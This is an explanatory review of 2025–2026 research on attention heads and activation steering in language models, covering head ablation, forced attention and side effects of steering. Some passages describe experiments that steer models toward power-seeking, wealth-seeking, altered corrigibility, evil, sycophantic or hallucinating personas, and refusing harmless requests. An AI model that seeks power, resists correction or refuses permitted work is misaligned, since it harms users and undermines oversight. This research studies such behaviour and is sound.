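### Forcing heads to look at the right word

To translate "it" into German, a model has to know the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, and that noun may be in an earlier sentence. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help with choices like this when translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Besides pronouns, they studied formal and informal "you", noun endings, and replies such as "I did", where some languages need the verb that English leaves out.

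*Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models* (2024) modifies one head so that a chosen word puts 99% of its attention on another, such as the German pronoun on its noun. The other tokens share the remaining 1% in their original proportions. A model counts as correct if it gives the right translation a higher probability than versions with one wrong word.

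EuroLLM-1.7B, one of the four models, has 3,840 combinations of head and word relation, so the researchers used gradients to predict which ones would help and, for most tests, tried only the top 3%. In one test on German pronouns, EuroLLM-1.7B scored 83.1% without intervention, and four of these combinations each raised that by 2.6 to 3.6 points. Every model had at least one "general-purpose" head, which was useful for different word relations, languages and kinds of choice.

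To measure overlap, Maka and colleagues listed the heads in EuroLLM-1.7B whose accuracy gain was more than half the largest gain for each language and kind of choice. They made similar lists based on attention. For missing verbs, both kinds of list overlapped heavily between languages. For pronouns, the attention lists overlapped heavily, but the gain lists overlapped much less. Gains for formality and noun endings were too small to distinguish from chance.

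One reason for the difference is that a head can attend to the right word without affecting the answer. Head 9 in layer 14 attends from the translated pronoun to the English one, but setting this attention anywhere from 1% to 99% did not significantly change accuracy. The researchers suspect that other heads do the same job. Such a head can appear on the attention lists for several languages without appearing on any of the gain lists. Small gains are also harder to measure than attention, so noise may explain some of the lower overlap.

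The overlap in gains seems to predict transfer better than the overlap in attention does. In earlier experiments, Maka and colleagues varied how many examples of each kind of choice the training data contained (*You Are What You Train*, 2025). They reported that the benefits spread between languages most for missing verbs and very little for the other choices, and did not spread from one kind of choice to another. The gain lists match this pattern better than the attention lists do, but the evidence is limited because only two kinds of choice have usable gains.

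The researchers also trained selected heads to attend this way permanently, with one set of German pronoun examples for training and another for testing. This kept between 28% and 96% of the gain from forcing the attention. BLEU, a measure of general translation quality, fell from 21.4 to 20.9 in the worst case.

### Remembered facts in different subjects

Jin and colleagues removed heads that favour either remembered facts or the prompt. These heads had similar effects on several subjects, but all the subjects were geographical.

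*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of subjects. Each prompt states a falsehood, for example that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then gives the model the same sentence to complete. The researchers measured how much each head raises the score of the remembered answer relative to the false one.

In GPT-2, the strongest heads vary in strength between subjects but always favour the same side. The heads of the much larger Pythia-6.9B are more specialised. Head 18 in layer 20 strongly favours remembered places and languages but has little effect on organisations, while the reverse is true of head 7 in layer 21.

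Head 5 in layer 24 even has opposite effects on two subjects, promoting the prompt's answer for places and the remembered answer for languages. Its average effect over all questions is close to zero, so a search on mixed questions would probably miss it. Amplifying it would presumably help with one subject and hurt with the other, but Campregher and colleagues did not test this separately for each subject.

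Two heads in GPT-2 favour the remembered answer. In a test on all subjects together, multiplying these heads' attention to the false word in the prompt by ten raised the share of remembered answers from 4% to 53%. But when the prompt stated the true fact instead, the same change reduced correct answers to below 70%. The heads seem to suppress copying from the prompt in general. Amplifying a head can help in one situation and do harm in another, even if the head does the same work everywhere.

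### Heads that one task can't do without

Some heads matter a lot for one task and hardly at all for many others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* finds them by removing small random sets of heads, typically 100 to 200 different sets, and recording the model's score each time. It then fits the formula

score = b + Σ xₕ

where b is the score of the intact model and the sum runs over the removed heads. A penalty pushes most of the xₕ to zero. If removing a head tends to cost 15 points, for instance, its xₕ will be around −15. The researchers remove the five heads with the most negative values.

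The table gives the change in score, in points. The general score is an average over four tests, including HellaSwag and MMLU.

| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B, task | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Qwen2.5-7B, task | Qwen2.5-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −40.6 | −1.0 | −60.5 | −1.0 |
| Code (MBPP) | −11.7 | −0.7 | −34.9 | −3.7 |
| Rhyming | −18.3 | −2.7 | −27.7 | −3.6 |
| Swearing | −80.0 | −0.5 | −61.2 | −0.3 |

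Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 6 points on GSM8K and about 1 on MBPP, so the choice of heads matters. Removing the GSM8K heads also lowered its score on a separate test of short calculations by 60 points. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by 23 points but the calculation score by only 2.

Two heads account for most of the GSM8K loss in Llama-3.1-8B. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work found one attending to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. If that is their main function, it isn't surprising that the model doesn't need them for tests with few numbers.

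However, the study doesn't report how removing the mathematics heads affects coding, or the reverse, which would be the most relevant comparison here. *CASS* (2026), a paper on merging models, compares the 20% of heads most specific to each task. It finds moderate overlap between coding and mathematics but little between many other pairs of tasks.

Bair and colleagues also excluded "universal heads", whose removal harms many tasks. Removing a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general tests. Excluding such heads makes the tasks appear to share fewer heads than they do. But universal heads are unlikely to be good targets for steering, because removing them often makes the model repeat itself, so they seem to support coherent output rather than any particular ability.

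Tasks may also share a head only because they share a format. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head in the first layer lowered the MMLU score from 60% to 24%, about the level of guessing. It did the same to three other multiple-choice knowledge tests but barely affected mathematics or code. The researchers found no such head in Llama-3.1-8B.

A head can be important for a task without being specific to it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tests for both by removing five of a model's 144 heads. Removing them harmed a copying task more than removing random heads did. To test specificity, the researchers measured how much more the removal harmed copying than arithmetic, and compared this difference with the same difference for random sets of heads. The result was inconclusive (p = 0.078).

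Other comparisons also find limited overlap. *Weight Patching* (2026) finds little overlap among the top heads for six instruction-following tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds 17 components that matter for all six tasks it tests in Llama-3.2-3B, but only three of them are heads, and the rest are MLPs. One of the three heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

Lists of top heads can understate how much tasks share heads, though, because several heads may perform the same function. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies heads involved in models' tendency to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets overlapped, and the effect of the shared heads carried over from one kind of relation to another.

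### Deduction, induction and abduction

In *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang and Lei (2026) fitted steering vectors for three kinds of reasoning at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Deduction draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, induction infers a general rule from examples, and abduction picks the most plausible explanation. The three vectors were nearly at right angles to one another.

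The researchers then steered the model with each vector and replaced later heads' outputs, one head at a time, with those from an unsteered run. Replacing the output of head 14 in the last layer had a fairly strong effect for all three kinds of reasoning. The researchers suggest that this head helps with reasoning in general.

A head with the same number also appears in some of Bair and colleagues' lists for Llama-3.1-8B, under arithmetic and under tests of biology and cybersecurity knowledge. But a head in the last layer has almost no computation after it, so it may simply favour words that look like answers. Wang and Lei did not amplify it on its own.

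The three whole-layer vectors did carry over to GSM8K, which was not used to fit them. They raised accuracy from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%, or by 20 to 27 problems out of 1,319. The effects are oddly similar for three nearly unrelated vectors, and the paper has no random-vector control. The researchers fitted the deduction vector by comparing a prompt that asks for brief reasoning with one that doesn't, so it may partly encourage the model to write out its working. They did not test whether the vector for one kind of reasoning helps with another.

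### Attention, damage and gain

Maka and colleagues distinguish three meanings of the claim that a head has a function. It can mean that the head attends to a relation between words, that the model needs the head to attend to that relation, or that the model improves when the head attends to it more. The third meaning is the one that matters for steering, but most of the evidence on whether tasks share heads comes from measuring attention, or from patching or removing heads.

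The harm from removing a head can be a poor predictor of the gain from strengthening it. Ma and colleagues found calculation heads that models needed, but strengthening those heads barely helped. If two tasks both needed these heads, removing them would harm both, but strengthening them might help neither. How strongly a head attends to relevant information can also be a poor predictor. In a test of completing sentences with the right name, Maka and colleagues found that heads already attending strongly to a relation generally did not help when made to attend to it more.

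The effect of removing or amplifying a head also depends on how well the model already does, because removal can't lower a score of zero and amplification can't raise a perfect one. Amplifying a head that has the same function in two domains may therefore raise the score in only one of them.

The evidence for shared heads may be compatible with the evidence for specialised ones, because the studies compare different kinds of task. Sahin, Webb and Frankland chose tasks that involve the same steps but differ in subject, whereas Bair and colleagues compared tasks as different as arithmetic and choosing the most likely ending to a story. Tasks may use the same heads to the extent that they involve the same steps.

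A direct test would amplify the same heads by the same amount in two domains and compare the gains with those from amplifying random heads. Held and Yang ran a similar test across languages, but they removed heads instead of amplifying them. The closest test of amplification is the forced attention in the translation study, which requires someone to mark the relevant words in every new example.

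## How steering one behaviour can damage other abilities

When several tasks share a head, steering it for one task can harm the others. Four studies from 2026 measure this harm or try to limit it. Most steer a model towards a behaviour, such as seeking power, joking or writing in verse, rather than trying to improve an ability.

### How a push moves attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study a kind of steering that adds a vector r to a head's query instead of its output. With a steering strength of λ, the score of a token with key k changes by

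λ (r · k) / √d

where d is the head's dimension. The softmax ignores anything added equally to every score, so only the differences between tokens matter. A token loses attention if its key lines up with r less well than the other keys do.

In this invented example, an attention head processes a problem about a $15 pizza and a tip of 1/5. Its query is (1, 0), r is (−1, 1) and λ is 1. The example omits the division by √d to keep the numbers simple. The last column shows the effect of SKOP, the paper's proposed remedy.

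| Token | Key | No steering | Steered | Steered with SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15" | (3, 1) | 49% | 67% | 87% |
| "1/5" | (3, −1) | 49% | 9% | 12% |
| "the" | (0, 0) | 2% | 24% | 2% |

Steering changes the query to (0, 1), and the useless token "the" now gets about a quarter of the attention.

Adding a vector to the residual stream is harder to analyse because it changes queries, keys, values and MLPs all at once, and Luo and colleagues leave it for future work. They do show that the change to the keys may matter less than one might expect. If steering adds the same vector to every key, all the scores for a given query move by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. (The cancellation is only approximate in models like Llama, which rotate each key according to its position in the text.)

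### Removing the harmful part of the push

Luo and colleagues define a head's focus tokens as the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of its attention. A head usually has fewer than 30 focus tokens in a prompt of about 250 tokens. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking and checked each head at each generation step. In 31% of these checks, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention.

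Removing every part of r that changes how tokens compare protects other abilities, but it also removes most of the steering effect, because steering a query can only work by changing how much attention each token gets.

SKOP, short for steering via key-orthogonal projections, mainly blocks movement from focus tokens to the rest. It runs the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary prompts and records how the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens. If the columns of U are the main directions of these differences, SKOP replaces r with

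r′ = r − UUᵀr

In the toy example, the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which lie mostly along the first coordinate. Removing that part of r leaves (0, 1), so the steered query is (1, 1). Attention still moves from "1/5" to "15", but "the" gains no attention.

SKOP makes this change only in the 20% of heads where r disturbs the focus tokens most, and steers the other heads with the original vector. With SKOP, the share of cases with a large loss of attention falls from 31% to 10%.

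### The loss on four benchmarks

The targets were four behaviours: truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). Luo and colleagues measured side effects using IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, along with ARC, HellaSwag and 100 problems from GSM8K. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The TruthfulQA column is the combined score for truthful and informative answers, and the other scores are averages over the four targets.

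| Method | TruthfulQA | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Vector added to the residual stream | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| ITI on every head | 66.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP and ordinary query steering have nearly the same effect on TruthfulQA, so their side effects are easy to compare. Query steering lowers the average score on the four benchmarks by 33 points, compared with 4 for SKOP. In Gemma-9B, the losses are 32 and 7 points. SKOP's loss is about eight times smaller in the first model and four to five times smaller in Gemma-9B, close to the paper's claim of five to seven times.

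The losses without SKOP are probably larger than most users would accept. Luo and colleagues chose each steering strength only for its effect on the target behaviour, and they applied ITI to every head instead of a selected few. When Skifstad and colleagues used ITI for truthfulness, MMLU scores did not fall.

A steered model may also lose some points because its answers are in the wrong form, rather than because it has lost knowledge. With a method that steers the input to each attention layer, a model scored 15.8% on ARC, well below the about 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give an answer that the grading script accepted.

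On GSM8K, though, there is direct evidence that the model overlooked information. With power-seeking steering, the model sometimes wrote that the cost of the pizza was missing, although the problem gave it. Errors of this kind appeared in 11 of 100 answers with query steering and 1 of 100 with SKOP. Accuracy was 75% without steering, 53% with query steering and 70% with SKOP, so these errors could explain up to half of the 22 points lost with query steering.

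The damage also grows with the length of the prompt. In another test, Llama had to find a fact hidden in a long text while being steered to put its answer in quotation marks. At 1,000 tokens, Llama found the fact almost every time under every method. At 16,000 tokens, it found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, compared with 72.6% under query steering and 88.2% under SKOP.

How well SKOP protects other abilities depends partly on the prompts used to fit it. With the usual mixture, which includes examples from GSM8K (one of the four tests), SKOP recovers almost 90% of the points that query steering loses. When Luo and colleagues used only reading-comprehension prompts, it recovered about half.

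### Fewer heads or a better direction

Luo and colleagues also tested whether steering fewer heads would be enough. In the next table, "risky heads" are the 20% of heads that SKOP changes, and the last column is the average of the HellaSwag and GSM8K scores.

| Heads steered in Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Risky heads only | 54.5 | 43.8 |
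| All except risky heads | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All, with a weaker push on risky heads | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| All, with SKOP on risky heads | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Steering fewer heads reduces the damage but gives up much of the gain in truthfulness. Steering only the risky fifth of heads does more harm than steering all the others, so which heads are steered matters more than how many. Changing the direction of the push works better than leaving heads out. The weaker push in row five has the same length as SKOP's, so SKOP's advantage doesn't come just from pushing less hard.

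### Three heads instead of the whole stream

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (*Steering at the Source*, 2026) found more favourable results for steering only a few heads. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate and defeatist. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

Strong steering of the residual stream can make a model's text incoherent while hardly affecting its MMLU score. When the researchers steered Qwen strongly towards humour and asked it about recycling, the answer broke down into long runs of the word "like" and scored 2.2 for coherence. For every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. A multiple-choice answer is so short that errors have little time to build up. Several of the side-effect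 tests described earlier used multiple-choice questions, so they could have missed this kind of damage.

To find the heads, the researchers compared each head's average output under a persona prompt and a neutral one. They ranked the heads by how much this difference contributed to the difference in the whole attention layer's output. In each model, the same three heads, all in one layer, stood out for nearly all the personas.

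Stronger steering can always produce more of a trait, but it reduces coherence, so Izawa and colleagues compared methods at equal coherence. The next table gives the highest trait score each method reached while keeping coherence above a set level, averaged over levels from 80 upwards.

| Model and persona | Stream after the MLP | Stream after attention | Whole attention layer | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
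| Qwen, humorous | 17.8 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama, defeatist | 40.4 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama, hallucinating | 26.4 | 56.3 | 36.3 | 38.5 |

Steering the three heads did best in 20 of 24 comparisons, counting tests that suppressed a persona as well as those that induced one. In the first row, steering three heads instead of the whole attention layer doubles the score. In the two Llama rows, it adds only two or three points, so most of the difference between steering the three heads and steering the stream after the MLP comes from the location rather than the choice of heads. The comparison doesn't include steering three random heads from the same layer.

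When Izawa and colleagues induced an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating persona, steering attention heads sometimes harmed MMLU and instruction-following scores more than steering the residual stream did. A method that better preserves fluency can therefore still do more damage to knowledge.

A related method steers attention outputs and varies the steering from token to token. *Improving Activation Steering* reports that this method reduced the average drop in coherence in persona tests on Qwen2.5-7B from 18.6 points to 1.9. The method changes both where and when to steer, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

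### Steering part of a head

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers individual numbers within a head's output. For example, multiplying only the toy head's second number by 1.5 turns (4, 3) into (4, 4.5). This avoids amplifying the first number, which is useful if that number pushes towards wrong answers.

Feng and colleagues first steered a single head in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and tested the model on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. The unsteered model scored 70.5%. Steering all 128 of the head's numbers with a method called SADI raised the score to 73.7%, while changing just one of them raised it to 74.5%.

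Steering this single number beat steering the whole head by about 27 questions out of 3,270. It was the best of the 32 numbers the researchers tried, so some of the advantage could be luck. In an example they give, the change made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely, so the gain could come partly from a general preference for "yes".

The full method, AUSteer, compares correct and incorrect answers to the same questions and selects up to 100 numbers that are consistently higher or consistently lower for the correct answers. It then scales each number up or down, with larger changes for the more consistent ones. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of common sense and arithmetic, so the steering here targets abilities.

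| Model | No steering | ITI | SADI | AUSteer on heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 59.0% | 59.5% | 59.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | 78.2% | 81.2% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.2% | 80.8% | 83.2% |

Steering parts of heads works at least as well as steering whole heads, and clearly better in Qwen3-8B. The paper calls this less intrusive because it changes fewer numbers, but changing fewer numbers doesn't necessarily do less harm. The main results include no test on unrelated tasks. The closest evidence comes from three people who rated text quality when models were steered towards less toxic or more helpful writing. They rated AUSteer 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than SADI on a five-point scale, but did not rate the unsteered model.

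### Choosing heads for long answers

Activation patching usually measures the effect on one next token, but no single token shows whether an answer is in verse. Generative causal mediation (GCM), which Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, measures the effect on whole answers instead. The model first answers "What is time?" in prose and in verse. The researchers then patch one head's output from the verse prompt into a run on the prose prompt, and calculate

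log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

A head ranks highly if patching it makes the complete verse answer more likely relative to the prose one.

The steering targets were all behaviours: writing in verse, refusing requests and giving more critical feedback. The measure of success includes a check for side effects, because an answer counts only if a judge model gives it full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency, so garbled verse is a failure.

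Averaged over three models and many settings, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by GCM, 34% with heads chosen by ITI's probes and 27% with random heads. The next table shows how success depended on the number of heads and the steering strength when the researchers tried to make Qwen1.5-14B refuse harmless requests.

| Strength | 5% of heads | 10% of heads | 50% of heads | All heads |
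|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 12% | 76% | 94% |
| 2 | 14% | 56% | 88% | 6% |
| 4 | 70% | 86% | 68% | 8% |
| 6 | 90% | 88% | 24% | 0% |

Steering every head weakly works slightly better than steering a few heads strongly, but steering fewer heads requires less careful tuning of the strength. With 5% of heads, the success rate stays at 80% or more for strengths from 5 to 9, whereas with all heads it drops from 94% to 6% when the strength goes from 1 to 2.

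The researchers measured these figures on the same 50 prompts they used to choose the heads and compute the directions. On new datasets, the success rate ranged from 10–30% for critical feedback to 40–80% for refusal, depending on the model.

### From behaviours to abilities

A steering vector changes attention according to the same formula whatever its purpose, so one meant to improve arithmetic could also pull attention away from important tokens. But steering meant to improve an ability may cause much larger or smaller losses than those in these studies.

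Steering can damage other abilities partly because of how experimenters choose its strength. If they increase power-seeking as far as possible and measure nothing else, they won't notice when the model's arithmetic fails. If they tuned the strength on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, they would see the score fall and choose weaker steering. But tuning protects only the ability being tuned and others that depend on the same computation. Steering for spatial judgement still lowered InternVL's scores on general questions about images, and Nguyen, Bair and Kolter prove that improving one task must harm another under certain conditions.

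The steered behaviour itself also causes some of the losses on other tests. A model steered to make up facts should do worse on MMLU even if its knowledge is intact, and a model steered to refuse harmless requests would fail almost any test if it refused to answer the questions. Steering for arithmetic doesn't conflict with answering history questions in this way.

Heads that control style may be unusually safe to change. In three of Qwen's layers, Izawa and colleagues removed the heads that contributed most to the personas, one after another. Trait scores fell sharply, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Heads that support an ability can be much harder to isolate, especially if they do something many tasks rely on, such as finding information in the prompt.
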